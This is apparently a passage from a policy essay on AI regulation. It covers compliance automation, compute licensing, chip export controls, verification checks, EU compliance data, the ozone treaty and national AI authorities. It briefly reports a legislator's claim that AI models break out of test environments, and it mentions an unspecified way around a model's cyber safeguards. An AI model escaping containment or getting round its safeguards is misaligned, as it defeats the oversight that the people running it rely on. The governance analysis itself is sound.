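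One proposal is to write an "automatability trigger" into a law, so that its duties begin only when a tool can do the compliance work cheaply. An example is a law against exporting, without permission, any model that makes it much easier for an untrained person to engineer a pathogen. It would take effect one month after the US Secretary of Commerce found that a suitable screening tool existed. The tool would have to be available to every covered firm on fair terms, cost at most $10,000 per model, and wrongly flag or wrongly clear no more than 1% of models.

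Even at that accuracy, people would still have to check the tool's warnings. If 10 models in 1,000 are dangerous, the tool finds nearly all of them but also flags about 10 harmless ones, so about half of its warnings are false. A large developer can pay experts to contest a false warning, while a small one may have to drop the model.

A bigger drawback of the trigger, which O'Keefe and Frazier acknowledge, is that dangerous models may arrive before the tool that screens them, and the law protects nobody until that tool exists. The Commission's first version of the Omnibus would similarly have started the high-risk duties once standards and other support were ready, with a final deadline in case they never were. The EU settled on fixed dates instead. Developers can plan for a fixed date, but the duties then start even if the support isn't ready.

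The 2021 cost estimates give a rough idea of how much automation would save. The paperwork in the table, which covers documents and information for users, accounts for €8,017 of the €29,277 total. If AI did 90% of that work at no cost, the total would fall by about a quarter, to about €22,060, or from 17% to 13% of the cost of the system. If AI also halved the cost of work on data, accuracy and robustness, but people still had to provide human oversight, the total would be about €15,300, or 9%.

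The gap between large and small firms in compliance cost as a share of revenue would also remain. A cost of €29,277 is 1.5% of revenue for a company that earns €2 million, and a share 500 times smaller for one that earns €1 billion. If automation halves the cost for both, the small company's share is still 500 times larger. But a small company decides whether it can afford to comply based on its own costs, so a lower cost could still bring it into compliance.

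Automation might do more by improving the quality of the work. In the simple model, if an AI tool raised the chance of success for the small firm with templates from 60% to 90%, its gap with the large firm would shrink from 35 percentage points to five. The tool would then be supplying the skill that the small British food businesses and many American meat plants lacked.

Whether a tool can automate compliance depends partly on the information the company can give it. Marino and Lane describe an "Inspector" program that checks an AI system against the law and a "Mechanic" program that repairs any faults. The Inspector needs complete and current information about the system's data, logs and intended use, and without it may pass a system that breaks the law. Marino and Lane note that verifying information from outside suppliers without direct access is still an unsolved problem. A start-up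 that builds on another company's model and has kept few records would be in a worse position than a large developer with the same tool.

O'Keefe and Frazier also worry that a few vendors could charge so much for such tools that mainly rich companies would benefit. They suggest that regulators approve the tools only when several vendors offer them, and they mention subsidies for smaller developers. These measures would help a company that wants to comply, but they would not have persuaded Meta to sign the Code of Practice, because Meta's objection was not about the cost of the paperwork.

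## Licences for computing power

Most of the EU's AI rules let a developer go ahead as long as it documents what it does. Under a compute licence, the developer must first get a government's permission, which may cover buying or exporting chips, training a model or releasing it. Of these activities, standing US rules require a licence only for exporting advanced chips, although for 18 days in June 2026 the government also required one for two of Anthropic's models.

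*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) explains why regulators are drawn to computing power. A large training run is hard to hide because its site uses a great deal of electricity. Governments can deny a buyer advanced chips, and they can count computing operations more easily than they can measure data or ideas. A small developer can be denied chips even if it could never write a sound safety framework, so licensing might depend less on the developer's capacity than the other rules do.

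### From application to refusal

The table shows what a full licensing system would involve and how much of it exists in the United States.

| Stage | Who applies | What the applicant declares | Who checks | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip export | Chip maker or reseller | Buyer, quantity and intended use | Commerce Department | In force |
| Training run | Developer | Planned operations, location and safety plan | Regulator, with the cloud company's records | Proposed only |
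| Model release | Developer | The model and its test results | Government evaluators or outside auditors | Proposed, apart from the order to Anthropic |

A developer might want to train a model with 3 × 10^26 operations on 50,000 rented chips. If each chip averages 4 × 10^14 operations a second, the run takes about 174 days. The developer declares these figures and its safety plan to the regulator, which can approve the run, refuse it or allow a smaller one. During training, the cloud company reports the chip-hours it bills. The declared run needs about 209 million. If the company reports 300 million, the developer has either trained for longer than it declared or used almost a third of the chip-hours for something else, and the regulator can suspend the licence until it finds out which. Evaluators then test the finished model, and the regulator can block its release or limit who may use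 it.

The declaration is easy, because anyone who rents 50,000 chips must know roughly how long they will run. But the safety plan and the tests need as much skill as they do under any other rule.

The United States once had a weaker version of the middle stage, which required reports rather than permission. An executive order of October 2023 required developers to report training runs above a set size. Cloud companies had to report clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations a second with very fast connections between machines, and to check the identity of foreign customers. A cluster at that limit would take about 12 days to perform 10^26 operations at full speed, or a month at 40% of full speed. The government revoked the order in January 2025. Ansari thinks the order proved that such reporting is workable, but nobody tested whether officials would have caught a company that hid a run.

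### Where chip controls held and where they failed

The US has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. In December 2025 the government agreed to let Nvidia, the leading chip maker, sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. By 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 chips from Nvidia and its competitor AMD for Chinese buyers, according to licensing records released by a congressional committee and described in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). None had shipped by that date, and Nvidia later said that it had stopped H200 shipments to China, so these licences provide no evidence about whether the buyers would have kept to the terms.

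The approvals provide evidence about the regulator. They included 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, both of which the Pentagon now lists as Chinese military companies. A New York Times investigation also found approved buyers with ties to blacklisted firms or to suppliers of China's military. If those approvals were mistakes, the department was mostly responsible, because its records listed the buyers.

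Control was weaker after chips had left the seller. Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data centre company and major Nvidia customer, faces allegations that it helped provide restricted chips to China. In November 2026 the department put Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies on its Entity List, which restricts their access to American goods. The same month it issued an interim rule on Chinese developers who rented computing power on restricted chips in overseas data centres. The earlier rules had not covered such rentals, so a data centre that offered them may have complied fully, in which case the fault lay in the rule's design.

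These are single cases, and they do not add up to a compliance rate. They do show how different the regulated actors are.

Nvidia has lawyers, sales records and a great deal to lose. After the Megaspeed reports, it announced that some overseas cloud companies would have to verify where their chips are. It could probably have required this earlier. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told Congress he had not known that anyone was diverting chips through Megaspeed. Senator Elizabeth Warren questioned him about his earlier statement that he had "counted every one" of the chips Nvidia shipped there. *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (Associated Press, 2026) reports her conclusion that technology billionaires cannot reliably police themselves. If Huang's account is right, even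 the richest seller in the industry could not see where its chips went. The public evidence does not settle whether he is right or whether Nvidia knew and was unwilling to act.

A small reseller has less information than Nvidia and less to lose. Suppose it is worth $3 million and would make $1.5 million from an order by a customer it knows little about. Since it cannot lose more than it is worth, refusing the order makes financial sense only if the chance of detection is above 50%. Nvidia would risk far more for a sale that hardly affects its profits. But the best-known case, Megaspeed, involved a large customer, so it does not show that small firms comply less.

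Licensing can be less effective against foreign states with greater capacity. If a data centre costs $1 billion with American chips and $1.4 billion with domestic ones, losing access to American chips costs a country with its own chip industry $400 million, while a country without one loses the whole project. Threatening to refuse a licence therefore works best on states that cannot make substitutes. Ansari warns that the dominance of a few manufacturers is coming to an end.

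### Was the licensing agency too small?

A staff shortage at the Commerce Department could produce the same failures. If few officials check what happens to chips abroad, violations by any seller are unlikely to be detected, and even honest sellers get little warning about bad customers.

The Megaspeed case fits this explanation badly, because the Commerce Department found the staff to investigate and the dispute is about what it did next. According to the New York Times, the department's agents had investigated the company for months before Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, and the case then went to the Justice Department in late 2025. Lawmakers criticised Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick for not acting sooner, and House Democrats are investigating whether Nvidia holdings associated with his family influenced his decisions. The Commerce Department says it followed proper procedure.

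However, newspapers rarely report the cases that an understaffed agency never opens, so staffing may matter more than the Megaspeed case suggests. More inspectors would also have trouble because, as Ansari describes, the export rules contain no means of verifying how a buyer uses chips after the sale. One could test the staffing explanation by adding inspectors in one country and comparing the same resellers before and after.

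### The order to Anthropic

On 2 June 2026 President Trump issued an executive order creating a voluntary scheme in which developers may give the government access to new models for up to 30 days before other partners get them. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* notes that the order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export licence before any foreigner could use its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models.

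The two are the same underlying model, but Fable has extra safeguards for public use, which are meant to stop people from using it for cyberattacks. The government had learned of a way around those safeguards. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the licence requirement covered foreigners everywhere, including those working for Anthropic in the United States. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

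Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected that the method had revealed only minor flaws that other public models could also find. The company still complied on the day the letter arrived, even though hundreds of millions of people had access to Fable. This is the clearest case in the evidence on AI of a rich company obeying an expensive order it thought was wrong. The same company retreated from its voluntary promise to pause, but the difference here was that a legal order applied to a product everyone could see.

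Even a company as rich as Anthropic, with all its engineers, could comply with the order only by doing far more than the letter required. A small developer could probably have switched off a model just as quickly, because that takes little skill. But a start-up with a single model would have had nothing to sell for almost three weeks, while Anthropic's other models stayed available.

The department exempted some trusted organisations from the Mythos restriction on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity, according to Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports that Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with the company "to analyze and approve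 Fable 5". Neither side said what Anthropic had changed in Fable. Outsiders can therefore see that the company complied, but not whether the order reduced the risk of cyberattacks.

Some of the work fell on Anthropic's customers. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advises companies to trace which of their internal tools send requests to the restricted models, and notes that foreign employees might use those tools indirectly. A large bank may already keep such an inventory, but a small software firm that built its product on Fable may have to start one from scratch, even though the rule is addressed to its supplier.

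The legal basis is also uncertain. According to Mondaq, the department had never treated a model itself as controlled technology. It also reports that the department's published opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 had led companies to believe that remote use of software was not an export. A customer with employees in Canada sued. Anthropic wants the government to have the power to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in statute.

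### Bills that would license releases

Members of Congress have proposed several such processes, none of which is law. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues say it would in effect formalise the administration's current practice. The discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act goes further by placing government evaluators inside AI companies, setting safety standards and letting the Commerce Secretary block dangerous models. It would also let the government's AI testing centre limit the inputs to a developer's models or how fast the developer's capabilities grow. If those inputs included computing power, this would be close to a true compute licence.

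In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), published by her office, Representative Sara Jacobs, one of the sponsors, argues that companies now write their own rules while their models break out of test environments. Her argument concerns both the companies' willingness and their skill, and the draft would address it by moving testing to the government. The MONITOR Act and the revised FRONTIER Act rely on independent organisations instead. This choice determines who needs the capacity to test. Representative Josh Gottheimer, quoted by MeriTalk, says that outside testers lack the capacity and the security clearances to replace government reviews. But the government would need time to build its own teams, and most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only after 18 months.

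Gottheimer's American AI Security Act would give the National Security Agency 30 days to review a model, and the review could be extended by another 30. The developer would have to hand over the model and information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans, and would generally have to follow the agency's recommendations. If the agency missed its deadline, the developer could release the model.

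That last provision makes the result depend on the regulator's staffing. If developers submitted 36 models in a year and the NSA could review only 24, 12 models would reach the public unchecked, even though every developer had obeyed the law. If the law instead required approval however long it took, those 12 models would form a backlog that would take reviewers six months to clear. A rich developer could rely on income from its older products in the meantime, while a small one might run out of money.

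The proposals also treat size differently. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have matched audits to a company's revenue and resources, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Representative Pramila Jayapal's plan has no exemption for small companies. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) reports that AI companies worth at least $1 billion would need a charter from Congress, and smaller ones would need one from a new federal authority. Executives would certify safety and compliance every quarter under penalty of perjury. This would be trivial for a company with a legal department but much harder for one with 15 employees. The plan is still only a framework and does not define an AI company.

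### Checks that do not rely on the applicant's word

Any licence for training depends on knowing how much computing power a developer used. Ansari points out that neither the EU's compute threshold nor the American order of 2023 came with an independent way to verify the figures developers reported.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two tasks. A verifier must confirm that the computing a developer declares produced the model the developer describes, and that this model has the properties the rule requires. The verifier must also confirm that there is no undeclared computing, in either known or hidden data centres. The paper sets out six methods, each of which could eventually accomplish both tasks on its own: security features in chips, taps on the connections between chips, sensors that measure things such as power use,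 whistleblower programmes, staff interviews, and national intelligence.

The table combines their assessment with Ansari's.

| Check | What it can reveal | Main weakness | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud billing records | Type and number of chips, hours used | Misses companies' own data centres | Usable now |
| Power meters | Very large continuous computing loads | Cannot tell AI training from, say, climate simulation | Usable now for rough detection |
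| Software that classifies computing jobs | Which jobs look like AI training | Untested against deliberate deception | Usable now if the data centre cooperates |
| Identity checks on cloud customers | Who is renting the chips | Providers do not coordinate | Near term |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Any kind of violation | Depends on how loyal and discreet the staff are | Little preparation needed |
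| Taps and sensors outside the chip | Whether activity matches the declaration | Unsolved technical problems | Needs research |
| Counters inside the chip | Operations performed | No working prototype secure enough for this use | Needs research |

Even the checks that work now are rough. In one test, software recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model. Suppose a data centre runs 10,000 jobs, of which 100 are AI training, and the software misclassifies 5% of each type. It would flag 95 of the training jobs and 495 of the others, so about five in six warnings would be false. Power meters also miss small training runs. Training the language model BLOOM used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, 0.15% of what a 100-megawatt site would use.

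Billing records are the most useful of these checks for licensing because they come from a company other than the developer. A small developer that rents its chips leaves these records even if it is dishonest or badly organised. Here the actors with the most capacity are the hardest to check, because a rich company that owns its data centres leaves no such records and a regulator would need meters, inspectors or witnesses instead.

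Counters inside the chip would work the same way for both. Nvidia's H100 chips already have counters for operations, but engineers designed them to find faults, not to resist tampering. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop a secure version, and that it would take another four years for enough chips to have it, a total of five and a half to eight years.

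Baker and colleagues note that a verifier could prove that a developer stayed below a limit on computing operations without showing that the limit made anyone safer.

### When the same capability needs less computing

As training methods improve, developers need fewer operations to reach the same capability, so a capability that once required a licence can later be reached below the threshold. The table assumes that a given capability takes a third as many operations each year as the year before. The cost starts from O'Keefe and Frazier's figure of roughly $100 million for 10^26 operations and leaves out any fall in chip prices. The last column assumes that the largest training run starts at 10^26 operations and doubles every six months, about the pace Ansari reports for leading models.

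| Years later | Operations for the same capability | Cost ($ million) | Operations in the largest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 × 10^26 | 100 | 1.0 × 10^26 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 33 | 4.0 × 10^26 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 11 | 1.6 × 10^27 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 3.7 | 6.4 × 10^27 |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10^24 | 1.2 | 2.6 × 10^28 |

After two years, a developer with $11 million could match a model that once took 10^26 operations and needed a licence, without needing a licence itself. Shortly afterwards, the number of operations required would also fall below the EU's threshold of 10^25. If efficiency only doubled each year, matching the model after two years would take 2.5 × 10^25 operations, still well under the American threshold. These estimates assume that poorer developers learn the better methods, which leading companies may keep secret for a while.

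Defenders of compute thresholds reply that the most capable models will still need the most computing. The last column supports them. In the second year, the leading developer uses 16 times as many operations as at the start, and each operation achieves nine times as much, so its run is equivalent to one 144 times the size of the original. A threshold of 10^26 operations would still cover it. The licence would apply to new capabilities when they first appear, and the government would have about two years to study them and prepare defences before cheap models had the same capabilities.

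Whether two years is enough depends on the danger. If a model can find flaws in software, companies may use the leading models to repair those flaws first. If a model can help an untrained person make a pathogen, that help may be as dangerous in the fourth year as in the first, and by then a company could provide it for about $1 million.

Ansari mentions a recommendation to raise the EU's threshold to 10^26 operations and review it regularly, which would spare small developers but leave more of the older capabilities below it. The AI Kill Switch Act sets its thresholds in dollars. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), it would cover systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year. This selects companies that can afford to comply, but a capability would fall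 below the training-cost threshold even sooner than below one set in operations, because falling chip prices as well as better methods would lower the cost of training.

To keep covering the same capability, the government would have to divide its threshold by three each year. By the fourth year the threshold would be 1.2 × 10^24 operations, which 400 chips like those in the earlier example could perform in about three months. Baker and colleagues designed their checks for thousands of chips running for months, and many of the newly covered runs would be too small to verify. Start-ups and perhaps universities would also need licences. They could easily declare their chip-hours but might not be able to test what they had built.

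## States as the regulated party: EU law and the ozone treaty

An international limit on computing power would bind governments before it bound any company. Each government would have to pass laws, employ inspectors and report to the other governments, which some could do far more easily than others. The European Union has decades of experience with this kind of arrangement, since its member states use their own officials to carry out thousands of common laws.

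*Obstinate and Inefficient* (Börzel, Hofmann and colleagues, 2010) analysed more than 6,300 breaches of EU law and found that powerful states were the most likely to break it, while small countries with efficient bureaucracies complied best. *Why Noncompliance* (Börzel, 2021) roughly doubled the number of cases, to 13,367, and also examined the effect of domestic politics.

### How a breach becomes a case

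The European Commission often opens a case against a government after a complaint from a citizen or a company. It also opens one automatically when a government fails to report that it has put into national law a directive, which is an EU law that sets goals for all members. The Commission first sends a confidential letter, and the government has one or two months to reply. If the dispute continues, the Commission issues a reasoned opinion, which explains how the state has broken the law and sets a deadline to comply. The Commission can then sue the state in the European Court of Justice, and can ask for a fine if the state ignores the judgment.

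Börzel counts reasoned opinions, because the Commission publishes details from that stage on and because governments settle many easier disputes earlier.

She measures a state's power by its votes in the Council, where national ministers adopt EU laws. The index is the share of all possible voting orders in which that state turns a losing coalition into a winning one. Suppose three states have 3, 2 and 1 votes, and a law needs 4. The first state is decisive in four of the six possible orders and the others in one each, so it has two-thirds of the power with half the votes.

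The two measures of capacity are income per head, a proxy for a state's resources, and the International Country Risk Guide's rating of bureaucratic quality. The rating covers officials' expertise, their independence from political pressure, and how the state recruits and trains them.

Power and administrative capacity have opposite effects on a state's compliance, so a single measure of "strength" would mix them up. A powerful state can withstand a fine or a long dispute with the Commission, so it can choose to disobey. A state with a weak administration may fail to apply a law that its government supports. In the simple model of compliance, power makes the penalty *S* less of a threat, while a good administration lowers the cost *C* and raises the chance of success *a*.

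The table places ten of the 15 countries that belonged to the EU before 2004. The number after each country is its rank by reasoned opinions received per year from 1978 to 2017, with 1 being the most.

| | Less efficient bureaucracy | More efficient bureaucracy |
|---|---|---|
| More power | Italy 1, France 5 | Germany 7, United Kingdom 11 |
| Less power | Greece 2, Portugal 3 | Netherlands 12, Sweden 13, Finland 14, Denmark 15 |

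In both rows, the efficient countries rank apart from the inefficient ones. Power makes a clear difference only among the efficient countries. Among the inefficient ones, the less powerful Greece and Portugal rank between Italy and France, which are both more powerful.

In Börzel's statistical model of the 15 countries from 1979 to 2012, voting power and bureaucratic quality both have an effect. Each additional point of voting power is associated with about 7% more reasoned opinions, and each additional point of bureaucratic quality with about 4% fewer. The two scales differ, so these percentages do not show which factor matters more. Income per head had no significant effect. Italy and France are rich but comply about as badly as Greece and Portugal, which suggests that money helps a state comply only if its officials can put it to use.

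Powerful states also resist longer once the Commission has caught them. Italy, France and Germany often fight their cases to the court, and some governments have defied even a second judgment. Portugal and Denmark usually give in early. Portugal breaks the law more often than Denmark because its administration is much weaker, but it has no more power than Denmark to hold out.

### Winning an easier law

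Five of the 15 countries (Belgium, Germany, Austria, Ireland and Luxembourg) comply less well than their power and capacity would predict. Belgium, for example, has little power and an efficient bureaucracy, but it ranks fourth.

Börzel's explanation begins with the negotiations over a law. A government whose voters distrust the EU can tell the other members that its parliament or public will never accept a demanding law, and so obtain a weaker one or an exemption. Denmark and the UK could do this credibly, but governments with pro-European voters could not, and they ended up with laws that required more change at home.

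Two powerful states with good administrations got different results when they negotiated an EU directive on environmental impact assessment. The UK already had voluntary assessments, but over more than forty meetings it still negotiated a shorter list of covered projects. Germany won no concessions that would have spared it large changes to its own rules, and it adopted the last of the required legal changes only in 2001, after the Commission had taken it to court twice.

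Britain's good record is therefore partly due to laws that required less of it. Downs and colleagues identified this problem with treating high compliance as success. A future AI treaty could produce the same pattern if governments with skilled negotiators negotiated duties they already met.

### What the cases leave out

Börzel (2001) acknowledged that no data measure the true level of non-compliance in the EU. The Commission lacks the staff to find every breach, relies partly on governments to report on themselves, and chooses which cases to pursue.

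Some of the likely biases would make her findings too weak. If the Commission went easy on powerful states, their real compliance record would be worse than the cases suggest. The same would be true of badly run countries if their citizens complained less. But another bias could exaggerate the benefit of capacity, because a skilled administration may also be better at appearing to comply. Governments sometimes hold off the Commission by reporting that they have written a directive into national law before they have done so correctly.

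Börzel asked legal experts at the 15 member states' offices in Brussels whether there was systematic bias for or against particular countries. Fourteen replied, and more than two-thirds saw none. They named France, Greece and Italy as the worst compliers, which matches the cases. But they may have known the Commission's figures, so their agreement is not fully independent evidence.

Changes over time are harder to interpret. Börzel treats the fall in the Commission's cases against member states since the mid-1990s as better compliance. Kelemen and Pavone, in *Where Have the Guardians Gone?*, argue instead that the Commission chose dialogue over enforcement to protect its other role, promoting European integration. Scheppele (2023), in *Treaties Without a Guardian*, relies on their finding that the Commission has brought fewer and fewer of these cases since José Manuel Barroso became its president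 in 2004. Condinanzi, Alberti and Burelli (2022), one of whom coordinates a national office that resolves such cases, question in *The Watchdog is Still Watching* whether the Commission has become more lenient. Hofmann adds that court judgments in these cases are back to their 1980s level, when the EU was much smaller, while cases that reach the court through national judges have risen sharply.

A fall in cases could mean fewer breaches, less enforcement or a shift to other courts. Comparing countries within the same year is safer, because a general drop in enforcement by the Commission would affect all of them.

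The cases also mostly concern the internal market. Finke, reviewing *Why Noncompliance?*, points to more severe breaches elsewhere, such as most members' refusal to follow the EU's scheme for resettling migrants. An AI treaty that touched national security might meet similar resistance, which better administration would do little to overcome.

### Members that had help before they joined

The 13 countries that have joined the EU since 2004 had little power, and most had weak administrations. Twelve of them nevertheless comply better on average than the older members. Lithuania's record is as good as Denmark's. When Greece, Spain and Portugal joined in the 1980s, by contrast, breaches rose substantially.

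Börzel attributes the difference partly to the capacity the later group built before joining. The EU gave candidates assistance and could refuse membership to any that failed to adopt its laws. This is among the best evidence that a regulator can create capacity where it is missing, but the prospect of membership gave candidates an unusually strong reason to use the help. Their early record may also look better than it should, because the Commission gave them a grace period before it pursued cases systematically.

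Some researchers suspect that the new members copied EU laws into their statute books without applying them. Börzel cites a comparison of 24 directives in four policy areas, which found that this problem was worse among new members than among old ones only in social policy.

### A treaty that pays for compliance

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 requires states to stop making and using chemicals that damage the ozone layer, which blocks much of the sun's ultraviolet light. The best known are CFCs, which manufacturers once put in refrigerators and spray cans. Industrialised countries had to end most uses of CFCs by 1996, while developing countries had until 2010.

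The richer parties pay for a Multilateral Fund that covers the added cost of compliance. If a factory needs $2 million of new equipment to make refrigerators without CFCs and would have spent $1.2 million on ordinary replacements anyway, the added cost is $800,000.

According to the Multilateral Fund, a technical panel estimates every three years what developing countries need to comply, and the parties then set the Fund's budget. The budget was $160 million for 1991–1993, between $450 million and $573 million for each later period up to 2023, and $965 million for 2024–2026. Recipients help decide how the Fund spends the money. A report to the parties published by UNEP, the UN's environment programme, lists developing countries on the Fund's executive committee, including Argentina as chair in 2024.

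By the end of 2025 the Fund had paid out $3.90 billion of the $5.14 billion pledged, according to the Multilateral Fund's *Pioneering environmental change*. The Fund has approved projects in 144 countries. The money pays for new equipment, national ozone offices, training for technicians and customs officers, and help with drafting laws. In the simple model, the equipment money lowers *C* and the training raises *a*.

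The Fund also separately tracks countries that use little of the chemicals, and these countries have received $350 million. A country that imports ten tonnes a year needs an ozone office and trained customs officers, much as one that imports 10,000 tonnes does. Compliance again has a fixed cost, but here other states pay most of it.

KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026) reports that the world has phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances. That percentage measures the total reduction, not how many countries complied. If 80 small countries each accounted for 0.005% of the original total, the world could have reached 99.6% even if all 80 had done nothing. The Fund's report that developing countries have completely phased out CFCs and four other groups of chemicals is stronger evidence of compliance. The Fund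 expects them to eliminate HCFCs, which replaced many CFCs and do less damage to the ozone layer, by 2030.

### Russia, Belarus and Ukraine

In 1995 Russia, Belarus and Ukraine told the other parties that they would miss the 1996 deadline. Their economies had shrunk sharply after the Soviet Union broke up, but they did not count as developing countries, so the Multilateral Fund could not help them.

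Under the treaty's procedure for such cases, a committee of ten parties looks into the reasons for the failure and recommends a response to the meeting of all parties. The first step is usually a plan with deadlines, often with technical or financial help. The parties can then issue a caution and, as a last resort, suspend some of a state's rights under the treaty.

The parties to the ozone treaty supported funding for Russia from the Global Environment Facility, an international fund for environmental projects, but expected data and a phase-out plan in return. They also asked Russia to restrict its exports of ozone-depleting chemicals, and Russia objected. Russia closed its CFC factories at the end of 2000, almost five years late, with money from foreign governments.

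Russia was powerful but lacked the means to comply on time, so penalties alone would probably have achieved little. But because the money and the trade limits came together, the case cannot show whether the money alone would have been enough.

### Whether CFCs were an easy target

The treaty may have succeeded mainly because the task was easy. A small number of chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the leading ones could profit from selling substitutes. The Fund's modest spending fits this view, since its $3.90 billion averages $27 million for each of the 144 countries over more than three decades.

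Favourable conditions cannot be the whole explanation, however. China and India could foresee the same substitutes as everyone else, but they joined only after the parties agreed in 1990 to create the Fund. Russia had few factories to close, yet it also needed foreign money. It seems that cheap substitutes made the Fund affordable and the Fund brought in governments that could not or would not pay for substitutes themselves. The same design might have failed if each country had needed $27 billion.

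The treaty now faces a harder test under the Kigali Amendment of 2016, which extends its limits to HFCs, gases used for cooling that do not harm the ozone layer but strongly warm the climate. Countries are to cut their use of HFCs by 80% by 2047, while demand for refrigeration and air conditioning keeps growing. allAfrica's *Rwanda* reports the technical panel's estimate that developing countries will need between $1.230 billion and $1.692 billion for 2027–2029. Another $965 million would cover only 57% to 78% of that.

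According to KT Press, countries' reported emissions of HFC-23, one of these gases, do not match estimates from atmospheric monitoring. Some governments may be measuring badly, which better equipment and training could fix, while others may be hiding emissions.

An AI treaty would have only one of the two favourable conditions. Few companies make the most advanced chips, but a government that gave up a powerful AI model would have no cheap substitute for it.

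### Which governments named their AI authorities

The EU's AI Act provides an early record of how well governments comply with AI rules. By 2 August 2025, each member state had to name a market surveillance authority, which enforces the act, and a notifying authority, which approves the bodies that certify some AI products. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act enforcement* (2026) reports that most countries missed the deadline. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026), the Commission's list in March 2026 showed a single point of contact for only eight of the 27 member states.

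The Future of Life Institute found that nine countries had named both authorities by 17 June 2026. Twelve had named one or made proposals, and six had named neither. At most six of the nine met the original deadline, because the laws that named the authorities in Finland, Italy and Slovenia took effect later. Denmark's law took effect on the day of the deadline.

The table sorts the institute's results by population and, for members that joined before 2004, by Börzel's assessment of their bureaucracies.

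| Group of countries | Both named | Partly settled | Neither named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10 million people (15) | 8 | 3 | 4 |
| Over 10 million people (12) | 1 | 9 | 2 |
| Older members, more efficient bureaucracy (9) | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Older members, less efficient bureaucracy (5) | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Members since 2004 (13) | 5 | 5 | 3 |

The laggards are not clearly the poorer or worse-run countries. Austria and Belgium, which are rich and have efficient bureaucracies by Börzel's measure, had named neither authority. Bulgaria and Greece, which are among the poorest members, had also named neither. Italy, the worst complier in Börzel's data, had named both. Her ratings are more than a decade old, and the groups are small.

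Population is a better predictor. If size made no difference, a split at least as favourable to the small countries would occur less than 2% of the time. The 10-million cutoff is arbitrary, but a 9-million cutoff gives much the same result, with seven of 13 smaller countries and two of 14 larger ones.

Part of the reason may be how many people have to agree. Hungary acted by government decree and Ireland by a statutory instrument, a form of secondary legislation. Germany's cabinet approved a draft law in February 2026, six months after the deadline, and both houses of parliament still had to pass it. Dividing the work among many agencies does not seem to have been an obstacle in itself, since Ireland gave market surveillance to 15 existing bodies.

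The difficulty of the task also mattered. All 27 countries had by then listed the bodies that protect fundamental rights under the act, which mostly meant identifying existing institutions. Naming an authority is the easy part of enforcement. The act also requires authorities to have enough money, staff and technical resources, and a country could name both required authorities on time but give them almost none of these.

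### The case for small jurisdictions

Tamsin Deasey-Weinstein, who leads AI work for the Cayman Islands' digital strategy, argues that small places can use their size to their advantage. The islands have 89,000 people, a small civil service and no AI regulator. In *When the framework doesn't fit*, she writes that rules modelled on the EU's AI Act assume regulators and assessment bodies that most countries lack. Her government plans to add AI to the work of its financial regulator and its ombudsman instead of creating a new agency. She says it can bring every relevant decision-maker into one room and test a policy within months. By her account, the EU set aside about €1 billion for its act and still fell behind.

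The speed of small EU members supports part of her argument. But she is describing her own programme and reports no results from it, so it is not yet known whether quick decisions lead to good supervision. A small government can also lose most of its expertise when one or two people leave. She asks for proper funding to build small states' capacity, and does not claim that they can manage without help.

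A small state's ability to enforce its rules also depends on whom it regulates. Hacker, Krishnan and Mauer, in *Global AI Governance*, distinguish the few countries where companies develop the leading models from the many where businesses only use them. A government can inspect and fine a local bank that uses an AI system without foreign help. It has much less power over the foreign company that built the model, which may have more experts than the regulator and could leave a small market at little cost.

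For that problem they recommend coalitions and international technical standards. Many standards bodies give each national member one vote regardless of the country's size, but a small country still has to send people who understand the subject well enough to influence the text before the vote.

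## What keeps institutions alive: democracies and AI rules

A rule can reduce harm only while it is in force, and governments have already abandoned or delayed several rules on AI. The United States revoked its 2023 order on reporting large training runs after 15 months, and the EU's Digital Omnibus postponed the duties for high-risk systems before they took effect. These cases are too few to show whether rules last because of their design or because conditions suit them. Political scientists have asked the same question about democracies, with far more data.

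### How long democracies lasted

In *What Makes Democracies Endure?* (1996), Adam Przeworski and colleagues counted how often political regimes began and ended in 135 countries from 1950, or a later date such as independence, until about 1990. Their data covered 4,318 country-years. They counted a country as a democracy if it held elections that the opposition had some chance of winning. Of the 101 democracies they found, 40 became dictatorships.

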